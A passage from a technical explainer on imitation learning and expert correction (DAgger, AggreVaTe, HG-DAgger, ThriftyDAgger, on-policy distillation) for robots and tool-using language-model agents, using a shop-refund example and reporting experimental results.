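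The gain was much smaller in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Cloning with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the model's own earlier guesses, reached 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on those guesses, so a wrong guess did limited harm.

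All three tests used simple linear models, which probably couldn't represent the expert's policy. Laskey and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on 100 random grid mazes with a simulated expert. DAgger clearly did better when the learner was a linear model, but the two did equally well when it was a large decision tree. This fits Foster and colleagues' result that asking the expert has no general advantage when the model can represent the expert's policy. Spencer and colleagues likewise argue that an interactive expert is essential only if the model can't represent the expert's policy and also reaches states that the expert never visits. They suspect that this combination is fairly uncommon when there is plenty of data.

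### When some mistakes matter more than others

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. In the shop, greeting a customer with "Hi" instead of "Hello" would count as much as refunding €180 instead of €18. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the more drastic example of a car learning to drive near a cliff edge. Once the car has gone over, the expert's advice is to go straight on, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only maximises agreement might therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

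Their method, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures the cost of each action. It runs the current policy up to a random step, tries some action there, and lets the expert finish the task. The total cost from that step onwards is the action's *cost-to-go*, written $Q_E(s,a)$. Training then favours actions with a low cost-to-go rather than actions that match the expert's. If an unnecessary question to a customer adds one step to the annotator's work and a refund of €180 takes 12 steps to put right, AggreVaTe treats the refund as 12 times as bad.

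After enough rounds with a no-regret method, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{AggreVaTe})\;\le\;J(\text{expert})+T\epsilon_{\text{class}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost-to-go of the best available policy, compared with taking the best action in each collected state. The factor $u$ no longer appears because the method directly measures how much each mistake adds to the cost-to-go.

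Collecting this information can take many more runs than DAgger needs, because AggreVaTe may need a whole run to measure a single action, while DAgger gets an answer for every state in a run. Ross and Bagnell suggest training a reasonable policy with DAgger first and then refining it with AggreVaTe.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much more capable than the learner. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. Turning onto the short road has a low cost-to-go, because the cost-to-go assumes that the expert takes over after the turn, and the expert can drive that road without trouble. The learner therefore learns to choose the short road, but in use it has to drive the road itself, and it will eventually fall if it can't steer precisely enough.

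### What correction costs a human expert

A planning program can label thousands of game states with no human effort, but a human annotator who corrects a 30-step run has to read the transcript and write up to 30 answers, many of them for situations that a better clone would have avoided.

People can also be bad at judging actions they aren't carrying out. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly through a forest. While the drone followed its own policy, a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done. The drone didn't respond to the joystick, so the pilot got no feedback on each turn and often steered too far. The pilot also reacted late to the drone's unexpected moves. The researchers added a line on the screen to show where the joystick was pointing,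 and had the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of normal speed.

Laskey and colleagues measured the problem in a study with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations by remote control. They then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's runs while watching them at half speed. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with DAgger, which used the labelled runs.

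Five of the students later tried to label their own remote-controlled runs with the actions they had just taken. The correlation between their labels and their real actions was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Inaccurate labels therefore probably explain some of DAgger's poor result, but the robot also reached awkward positions during its runs that required more complicated actions. The study doesn't separate these causes, and it covered only two rounds of correction.

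Annotators who correct tool calls should find part of this easier. The transcript doesn't change while they think, and `issue_refund(4417, 18.00)` is easier to specify exactly than a turn of a joystick. But they still don't see the result of the call they recommend, and they have to understand a situation they didn't create.

Letting an unfinished policy act can also do damage. The drone's pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent a crash, so the training data left out some of the most dangerous states. DAgger's guarantee then holds only if some policy can learn to stay within the safe region. The shop can avoid the danger by running the clone in a copy of the shop where no real money moves, if the copy behaves like the live one.

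Finally, the expert's answers contain the expert's mistakes. DAgger's bound compares the learner with the expert, and *RLIF* (2023) shows that a comparison with the best possible policy must also include how far the expert falls short of that policy. Correction can bring the learner's performance up to the expert's without reducing that shortfall.

### Letting the human take over

Mixing control step by step, as DAgger does when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, is also difficult for people. A driver whose steering works only some of the time may feel a delay and overcorrect. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) instead let the human decide when to take over. The person watches the learner, takes full control when it gets into danger, returns it to a safe state and hands control back. Only the person's actions during these takeovers are added to the training data.

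Kelly and colleagues tested this on steering a car around stationary vehicles. Each method started from a clone trained on 10,000 human actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the driver lost control more often. In a small test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the plain clone left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger did neither. They warn that this test included too little driving to support firm statistical conclusions.

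HG-DAgger needs a person who watches constantly and can recognise danger in time, so a wrong refund that looks normal would go uncorrected. The person also takes over after the learner has gone wrong, so the new data show how to recover from the mistake but may not show how to avoid it. An annotator who steps in after a wrong €180 refund teaches the clone to reverse it. With DAgger, the annotator would also label the earlier state with the correct amount.

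### Asking only when help seems necessary

Constant watching is impractical if one person supervises many learners. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help when a state is unfamiliar or risky. It detects unfamiliar states by training several policies on different samples of the data and measuring how much their actions differ. It detects risky states by training another network to estimate the chance of completing the task. The second check matters because a robot can fail at a delicate step it has seen many times.

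The supervisor limits how often the robot can request help, for example to about 1% of steps, and the method uses the states the robot has already visited to set its thresholds. Once a person takes over, they keep control until the robot's proposed actions are close to theirs and the estimated risk is low.

Hoque and colleagues tested five methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger requests help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ from the human's, and LazyDAgger does the same but makes each takeover last longer. The counts in the table are averages for successful training runs.

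| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success without help after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | None | None | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger collected about twice as many human actions per run as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its advantage. The amount of data probably doesn't explain all of it, since a version of ThriftyDAgger that checked only for risk used 35.1 human actions per run and succeeded 49% of the time.

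Whether ThriftyDAgger saves effort depends on how long it takes a person to switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B=C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching and $I$ is the number of human actions in each takeover. Time is measured in actions. By this formula, the table's figures give ThriftyDAgger a lower burden than HG-DAgger only if each switch costs more than about 38 actions. The formula leaves out the time spent watching, however, which HG-DAgger requires throughout. An annotator who has to read a long transcript before giving an answer also has a high switching cost, so a few long takeovers may suit tool use better than many short ones.

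In a further study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. They played a card-matching game while supervising with ThriftyDAgger, but couldn't play with HG-DAgger because they had to watch all three robots. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger also required fewer takeovers and fewer human actions.

A method that consults the expert only when the learner seems uncertain will miss confident mistakes. If all the policies learned the same bad habit from the annotators, they will agree, and the mistake won't look unfamiliar.

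### An imitator that defers when it is unsure

The methods above assume that a task can start again after a failure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption. Its imitator learns during a single run that never resets, like a sales representative who can't restart a relationship with a client.

The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each one a probability. It updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act, and takes seriously only the most probable models. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability:

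$$\pi_I(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\text{top models}}\pi'(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a \pi_I(a\mid h).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and the leftover probability $\theta$ is the chance that the imitator defers, letting the demonstrator choose. Suppose one model predicts that an annotator would refund a customer with probability 0.9 and send a replacement with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator refunds with probability 0.6, sends a replacement with probability 0.1 and defers with probability 0.3. If both models predicted 0.6 and 0.4, it would never defer, because the models would agree on how often the annotator chooses each action.

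If the true model is among the top ones, the lowest probability that these models assign to an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. The imitator then never chooses by itself an action that the demonstrator would never take. If we include the times it defers, the total probability of any action at a given step is at most $1+\theta$ times the demonstrator's.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of the imitator deferring to the demonstrator tends to zero over time, though deferring may never stop completely. They also prove that events which would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The earlier bounds assume a loss of at most 1 per step, but this result requires no limit on how bad an event can be. However, as an event becomes rarer under the demonstrator, the guaranteed limit on its probability under the imitator falls much more slowly.

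In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It considered 531,441 models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it deferred an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. About three in eight steps involved a request, and it deferred on roughly 4% of those.

The proofs don't explain such good performance. They limit the sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps to

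$$|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $w$ is the initial probability of the true model and $\alpha$ sets how improbable a model must be before the imitator ignores it. The simulation had 17 actions and $\alpha=10^{-14}$. If all the models started out equally probable, the limit is about $2\times10^{50}$, which says nothing about a run of 32,768 steps.

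Applying the method to a language model would be harder still. The list must include the true demonstrator, and the developer must choose $\alpha$ well below the unknown $w$. Nobody can list and compare every plausible model of a human annotator, so a practical version would need an approximation, such as a small group of networks, and would lose the guarantee. The demonstrator must also remain available indefinitely.

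### When correction cannot help

An expert can't teach a recovery that they are unable to make. If the clone has deleted the only list of affected customers, the useful correction is the action the expert would have taken just before the deletion. In such tasks $u$ can be close to $T$, so DAgger's bound can grow with $T^2$, as the bound for plain cloning does.

Another obstacle is that correct labels can't supply information missing from the learner's observations. About 29% of the drone's failures in the sparser forest occurred because its camera had too narrow a view, often when it turned to avoid one tree and hit another that it could no longer see.

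An expert who knows more than the learner may also never demonstrate how to find out what the learner doesn't know. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the learner needs to explore, but the expert has no reason to show it how. In the shop, an annotator who has heard by phone that a parcel is lost will answer "refund" in every state and never "check the parcel's status".

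Correction helps if the learner's own actions reveal the missing fact. In Ortega and colleagues' gambling task, an informed expert could name the best arm after each of the learner's pulls. The learner could then find out which patterns of wins and losses indicate which arm, and stop treating its own choices as evidence. But if the expert would never take the action that reveals the fact, more answers from that expert won't teach the learner to take it.

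The simplest precaution is to show annotators only what the clone can see, so that they too have to look up what they don't know. Their answers may then be worse than a fully informed expert's, but easier for the clone to imitate. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) analyses the same trade-off for language-model agents, where the teacher can be another model.

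## How well does expert correction work for language models that use tools?

In published work on tool use, the expert is almost always a stronger model, because it can correct thousands of runs with no human effort. Researchers call this model the *teacher* and the learner the *student*. Most of the evidence is therefore about how well small models learn from larger ones, rather than from people.

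### Handing over a half-finished task

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger for agents that fix bugs in software. Because DAgger leaves the learner in control, a run may never reach a working fix, and a developer then can't use the software's tests to check the expert's advice. Asking at every step also forces the expert to reprocess the transcript each time, as Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*. The adapted method lets the expert finish the job:

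1. The student works on a bug for a random number of turns, between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over, with the student's transcript as its history, and continues until it submits a fix. Software rewrites the transcript in the expert's usual format, and no message mentions the change of model.
3. The developer runs the tests and discards the run if any test fails.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns only.

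If the expert takes over after turn $k$, the loss for the run is

$$-\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The student's turns remain part of each state $s_t$, but training doesn't teach the student to repeat them. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it, so the student could learn how to recover from a failed search.

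The student in the main experiment was a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on 2,000 recordings of its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified problems the student solved after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs | 39.0% |
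| 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrected runs, but without a filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |

Replacing a third of the demonstrations with corrected runs, with almost the same number of examples, raised the score from 36.0% to 40.0%. Chance could plausibly produce this difference of 20 problems out of 500 in a single comparison, but it is less likely to explain the overall pattern. The student model solved 23 more problems when trained on about 1,900 examples, half of them corrected runs, than when trained on 2,000 demonstrations. Corrected runs also worked better than demonstrations for a student with 7 billion parameters.

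Comparisons with other projects are less reliable. A similar model, trained on about 5,000 demonstrations, scored 40.2% according to its developers but only 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it. The advantage of correction is therefore clear only between models tested in the same way.

As in HG-DAgger, nobody labels the student's own turns, so corrected runs show how to continue after a wrong step but not how to avoid it. Demonstrations can fill some of that gap, which may be why mixing them with corrected runs worked best. Discarding failed runs also removes from the training data any mistake the expert couldn't repair.

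Lauffer and colleagues tested whether it matters when the expert takes over. They trained three student models on equal numbers of demonstrations and corrected runs. The student whose expert took over within the first six turns solved 31.0% of problems, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later takeovers help more, but the best and worst students differed by only eight problems.

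### Why passing the tests was not enough

Training on the student's turns as well as the expert's removed nearly all of the benefit, although every run had passed the tests. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) suggests one reason. Fine-tuning a model on its own unedited answers made it worse at following instructions, at every practical learning rate. Such data should change nothing on average, because they match the model's probabilities exactly. But each small batch differs from the average by chance, and once training on one batch has changed the model, the rest of the data no longer match it.

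The tests also check only the finished code. An agent can get stuck in a loop and still fix an easy bug, and the whole run, including the loop, then enters the training data as a success. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run in which the agent took an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row.

In the 32-billion-parameter experiment, this filter removed only 45 runs, or 3.6%. Keeping them lowered the final score from 40.0% to 36.4%. A few runs could have this large an effect because log loss is summed over actions, so a run with 30 nearly identical file reads gives the model 30 examples of rereading the file.

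The smaller student learned from a 32-billion-parameter expert that was itself prone to loops, and the filter removed 8.5% of its runs. This student solved 13.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of problems, before the extra training, 17% after training with the filter, and 11% after training without it. The earlier robot-arm experiments had shown that clumsy successes make poor demonstrations, and here a few of them were enough to cancel the benefit of correction.

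### How far students drift from their expert

Lauffer and colleagues also measured policy-induced shift directly. They collected 50 runs from each model on a set of ten problems. After every turn, another model converted each transcript so far into 4,096 numbers, giving similar numbers to similar transcripts. Each transcript is then a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and the distance between the student's cloud of points and the expert's is

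$$\|\mu_S-\mu_E\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of each cloud and $\Sigma$ is its covariance, which describes how the points spread around the centre. This quantity, the Fréchet distance, is zero when the two clouds have the same centre and the same spread.

The distance dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Both students had already trained on the expert's recordings, and the larger one drifted about as far as the smaller. Groups of the expert's runs stayed close to each other throughout, so the distance didn't grow just because transcripts generally tend to spread out.

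This is good evidence of policy-induced shift in models that use tools, but weaker evidence of compounding error. Every difference stays in the transcript, so the student's distance from the expert can stay large after a single unusual choice. The distance also grows when the student takes a different but equally good route.

### Correction at every turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stay closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At every turn, the teacher proposes an action, and the system carries out either that action or the student's. DAgger's mixing weight $\beta$ sets how often it uses the teacher's action, and falls towards zero during training. The student always trains on the teacher's proposal, so when the student makes a mistake, the data include what it should have done instead.

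In a second version, the student starts the run and the teacher finishes it, as in Lauffer and colleagues' method, but the teacher still labels every turn. The paper calls this version "AggreVaTe-style", but it shares only the order of control with AggreVaTe and doesn't measure how each action affects the outcome.

Changhao Li and colleagues used a coding model with 30 billion parameters to teach students with 4 and 8 billion. They trained the students on up to 2,338 software tasks and tested them on 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, because 34 would not run on their system. They compared their method with cloning on successful demonstrations and with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own runs. They also tried GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that makes several attempts at each task and strengthens the actions in attempts that score above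 the group's average.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing turn by turn gave the best result for both students, about four points above on-policy distillation. It also came first on 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, but it beat distillation there by only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger. Cloning alone accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement from the untrained student to the best one.

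The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, which its developers had chosen for moderate difficulty. If every attempt at a task fails, all the scores are equal and the task provides no training signal. This will often happen with a student that solves 8% of problems.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the 4-billion-parameter student's probabilities differed from the teacher's in states the student reached itself. Under cloning, the average divergence per token fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixed runs, it fell initially and then stayed near 0.10. Further training on the teacher's states evidently made the clone less like the teacher in other states, which a test on the teacher's recordings could easily miss.

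The number of problems solved supports the same pattern, but more weakly. On a subset of 100 problems, the clone peaked at 20 solved and ended at 19, while the student trained on mixed runs reached 26. A language model that judged the failures found syntax or runtime errors in 20.3% of the clone's unsuccessful fixes and 15.9% of the mixed student's.

All these scores are far below the current frontier. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified for ByteDance's computer-use agent, and an agent discussed earlier solved 76.1% on its first attempt. The experiments show that correction can bring a small student closer to a stronger teacher, but not that it would improve a frontier model, which may have no stronger teacher.

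### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own rollouts, using the teacher's probabilities as the training signal. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced a general version in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, after noticing that the teacher could serve as DAgger's expert. On summarisation, translation and arithmetic tasks, their students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as students trained with earlier distillation methods. According to Fu, Huang and colleagues, the method has since become a common part of training reasoning and agentic models, including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

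Thinking Machines Lab uses a simple form of the loss. The student writes tokens $w_1,w_2,\ldots$ in its own rollout, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_k \log\frac{\pi_\theta(w_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_E(w_k\mid s_k)}\right],$$

where $s_k$ is everything before token $k$ and $\pi_E$ is the teacher. The contribution of a token is large when the student considered it likely and the teacher didn't. Suppose the shop's student refunds €180 instead of €18. If it gave the wrong amount a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.001, this token contributes $\log 400\approx 6$. Training then makes the student less likely to write it.

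This quantity is the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence, while cloning minimises the *forward* one. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to look up an order by number or by email address, and the student always uses the number. The reverse divergence is only 0.69, because the teacher often uses the number too. The forward divergence is infinite, because the student never uses the email address, which the teacher uses half the time. A small student may benefit from learning one good method instead of trying to learn them all, but Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that minimising the reverse divergence reduces the variety of the student's answers and makes training unstable where the teacher is uncertain.

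The method needs the teacher's probabilities because it scores tokens that the student wrote. If the teacher supplied only its own answer, `issue_refund(4417, 18.00)`, the developer wouldn't know how low a probability it gave to €180. Most commercial models don't provide probabilities for arbitrary text, and a teacher from another model family may divide text into different tokens, which complicates the comparison. Lauffer's and Li's methods can use commercial models because they need only the text of the teacher's actions.

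Distillation can take little compute when the teacher's token probabilities are available, because the teacher only has to read a finished run once, not write one itself. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the Qwen team in which distillation reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition with 1,800 hours of graphics-processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours. A score for each token gives the student much more information than a single pass or fail, but the saving may not be as large on long tasks with tools.

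### A weak start and late mistakes

On-policy distillation works poorly if the student can't yet produce reasonable runs, so Agarwal and colleagues began with fine-tuned students. Thinking Machines Lab explains that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a student to write tokens it would never have tried, while training on the reverse KL divergence mainly shifts probability among things the student already does sometimes.

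In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 13 of 100 problems after distillation on about 3,000 examples. It solved 20 with mixed runs, because the teacher could carry early runs to a useful conclusion. Distillation started without a separate cloning stage on the same tasks, and a developer who cloned first would probably avoid part of this weakness.

Another difficulty with long tasks is that a model may teach well in the states it normally reaches but poorly in the confused states its student reaches. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, found that the teacher assigned lower and lower probability to the student's text as a run went on, and that longer training barely reduced this effect. They take this as a sign that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable. The lower probability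 alone doesn't prove this, since a reliable teacher would also assign lower probability to the text of a student that made more mistakes.

The remedy from Gengsheng Li and colleagues gives stronger evidence. The teacher takes every turn at the start, then fewer and fewer, and none in the last fifth of training. The loss is the reverse divergence on the student's turns and the forward divergence on the teacher's. The forward divergence is meant to make the student learn everything the teacher demonstrates. The team tested this method on household tasks, simulated science experiments and online shopping, with students of three sizes and a 30-billion-parameter teacher that succeeded 27.7% of the time.

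| Average success rate | 0.6B student | 1.7B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 11.3% | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| Teacher's turns gradually withdrawn | 15.0% | 19.9% | 25.4% |

Withdrawing the teacher during training was essential. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 16.1% when the teacher took a fixed quarter of the turns throughout training, no better than with ordinary distillation. When the teacher took three quarters of the turns, the student scored 14.8%, even though it earned more partial credit. It had apparently learned to reproduce steps of the task without learning to finish it alone.

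Agreement with the teacher late in a run can also be misleading. *ATOD* (2026) reports that the student's and teacher's probabilities differed more in early turns than in late ones. By the late turns, both models were continuing a transcript that might be full of errors, so they could agree even if the student had learned nothing useful. Suppose the shop's student refunds €180, which is the wrong amount, and then writes an email confirming a refund of €180. The teacher may assign the email a very high probability because it matches the transcript, so distillation on the email would not reveal the mistake.

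Most turns are routine, and *ToolOPD* (2026) points out that a few choices of tool or argument usually decide whether a long task succeeds. A loss that treats all tokens alike can therefore give these choices too little weight. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) addresses this by choosing at which turns to use the teacher's advice and how much weight to give it.

*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) goes further and lets the teacher decide which tool calls run. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, students that had started with this method scored 2.5 to 2.8 points higher with four attempts than students that had started with ordinary on-policy distillation. In the shop, such a teacher could stop a wrong refund before any money moved, but the student would then get less practice at correcting wrong refunds.

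### Teachers that see hidden information

A teacher doesn't have to be much more capable than its student if it has extra information. *LEAP*, the method in *Better than Your Teacher*, gives the teacher information that the student never sees. This includes the locations of objects in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and the features of the right product in the WebShop store. In a set of command-line tasks, it is the correct command. The student acts alone, and the teacher rewrites the reasoning and actions at points where a failed run went wrong. The student then trains on all the corrections so far, as in DAgger.

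The teacher is instructed to use the hidden facts without revealing them. If a student is searching drawers for a phone that is on a desk, the teacher should explain that phones are often on desks. The student can apply that advice in another house without knowing where the phone is.

| Task and measure | Clone before correction | Best student after correction | GPT-4o acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
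| ALFWorld, success in new games | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, score out of 100 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Command-line tasks, success | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The students were Llama models with 8 billion parameters, except in the command-line tasks, where the best student had 70 billion. The teacher was GPT-4o, which had access to the hidden information when it corrected them. The students outperformed GPT-4o when it acted without that information. This is the right comparison for practical use, but it doesn't show that the students outperformed the informed teacher.

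In ALFWorld, most of the gain came from the first round of corrections, which raised the success rate from 65.7% to 91.0%. The rate fell to 83.6% in the second round and recovered to 91.8% in the third. Another round therefore doesn't guarantee a better student, so the developer needs to test every version.

*Better than Your Teacher* gives a bound that shows what the hidden information can cost. If $J$ is the average total reward, then at least one student in the sequence satisfies

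$$\frac{J(\text{student})}{T}\;\ge\;\frac{J(\text{teacher})}{T}-H\,(\epsilon+\gamma).$$

$H$, like the earlier quantity $u$, measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, and $\gamma$ is the average regret after the given number of rounds. The term $\epsilon$ measures how much the teacher's actions differ from anything a student without the hidden information could choose. Giving the teacher more information improves its performance but can raise $\epsilon$.

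An experiment in ALFWorld varied how freely the teacher could use information hidden from the student. After one round, the student succeeded in 73.1% of games with a teacher that used almost none of this information and in 91.0% with one that used a moderate amount. With a teacher that used it freely, success fell to 5.2%, far below the clone's starting level. That teacher based its reasons on facts unavailable to the student, such as heading straight for a particular stove burner because the kettle was there.

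Most of the gain in ALFWorld came from the hidden information. The 8-billion-parameter student also reached 91.8% when it taught itself, with the facts available only during correction. Self-teaching helped in WebShop too, but the student did not outperform GPT-4o there. A shop could apply this by letting a model see the correct refund while it corrects a failed run, as long as the corrections explain how to find the amount with the available tools.

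### Teachers that make mistakes

A teacher's errors become the student's training data, just as an annotator's do. Dropping failed runs removes some of these errors, but in on-policy distillation the teacher often produces no complete answer to test. A teacher with a higher score may also fail to help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that distillation works only if the two models approach problems in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't provide.

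*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a form of distillation that collects the student's runs and the teacher's probabilities once and reuses them throughout training. This saves computation, but it repeatedly trains the student on the same bad advice. A teacher can give good advice about most of a solution and still get its own answer wrong, so discarding every problem it fails would waste useful data.

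They first train a copy of the student only on problems the teacher solved. For the other problems, they calculate how much this training changed the probability of each token in the student's stored run:

$$\ell_t=\log\pi_{+}(w_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{0}(w_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original student and $\pi_+$ is the copy. If $\ell_t$ is consistently high, the run resembles behaviour that the reliable lessons made more likely, and the method gives the whole run more weight. Low values reduce the weight, but never to zero.

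This method raised a 4-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics competition from 66.4% to 69.1% and on a coding test from 42.7% to 44.5%. The gains are modest, and neither task involved a series of tool calls. The weights also measure similarity to successful lessons rather than correctness. If the teacher has a bad habit that its tests don't catch, the copy will learn it, and the method may then favour other runs that contain it.

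As with noisy annotators, if the teacher makes a mistake more often than it chooses the right action, asking it repeatedly won't correct the mistake. A model acting as the teacher may be especially likely to repeat such a mistake, since all its answers come from the same network.

### Human correctors

People correct computer-use agents during training. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* describes a system in which the latest version of the agent proposes actions, with its reasoning, at every step of a task on a virtual machine. An annotator accepts one of them or substitutes a better action and reasoning, and immediately sees the result. ByteDance previously had annotators correct finished recordings, which revealed a weakness only after the agent had failed.

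This arrangement gives annotators the feedback that the drone pilot lacked. ByteDance calls the data strictly on-policy, but once an annotator replaces an action, the run continues from a state that the agent might not have reached on its own. The agent scored 47.5% on OSWorld, but its training also included synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the corrections alone.

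People also intervene for reasons other than mistakes. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users took over when an agent chose the wrong filter or got stuck in a loop, but also when its choice didn't match a preference they hadn't stated. Some stepped in to handle a difficult menu, or to prevent an error they couldn't undo. A developer who treated every takeover as a correction could teach an agent one user's preferences as general rules, or teach it that a good action was wrong.

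Human recordings remain useful where models can't yet supply good runs. *UI-Mate* collects them because automated runs favour tasks that current agents can already do, in environments that are easy to set up. However, these recordings are demonstrations rather than corrections.

Robotics gives clearer measurements of repeated correction. On two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket, *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that average progress rose from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round of DAgger and to 79.8% after a second. Each round let the robot get further, so the next corrections could deal with later stages. Training only on the interventions reached 69.8%, which was worse than training on the complete corrected runs. In the coding experiments, by contrast, training on the student's turns did harm. Whether to keep the student's own actions seems to depend on the task and on how good those actions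 are.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in who creates the states, who supplies the actions to learn from, and what access the developer needs.

| Method | Who creates the states | What the student learns from | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Expert | Expert's actions | Recordings |
| Expert takes over partway | Student, then expert | Expert's actions after the takeover | An expert that can finish the task, and preferably a test |
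| Mixing turn by turn | Student and teacher | Teacher's action at every turn | An answer from the teacher at every turn |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens | The teacher's probabilities |
| Distillation with withdrawn guidance | Teacher at first, then student | Teacher's probabilities at every turn | The teacher's probabilities, and a teacher that can act |
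| LEAP | Student | Corrected reasoning and actions | A teacher and hidden facts about the task |
| Live human correction | Agent and annotator | Accepted or replaced actions | An annotator for every run |

If the shop can use a stronger model only through a commercial service, it can have that model either take over from the student or give its own answer at every turn, provided the service's terms allow such training. Taking over is simpler and lets the shop check the final result, while an answer at every turn also shows the student what to do instead of its mistake. If the shop runs the teacher on its own computers, it can also use distillation, ideally after some cloning. A shop without a stronger model may still have records of the correct refunds, and the results in ALFWorld suggest that such records could make an ordinary model a useful teacher.

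## Can a model learn to recover without an expert on call?

Correcting a model as it trains requires an expert who is available throughout. A developer without one can collect better recordings, let the model try actions and see the results, or write a program that scores finished tasks. Better recordings require only some software and an expert for a limited time. Trying actions also requires an environment where mistakes do no harm, and scoring requires a reliable test of success.

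### Disturbing the expert during recording

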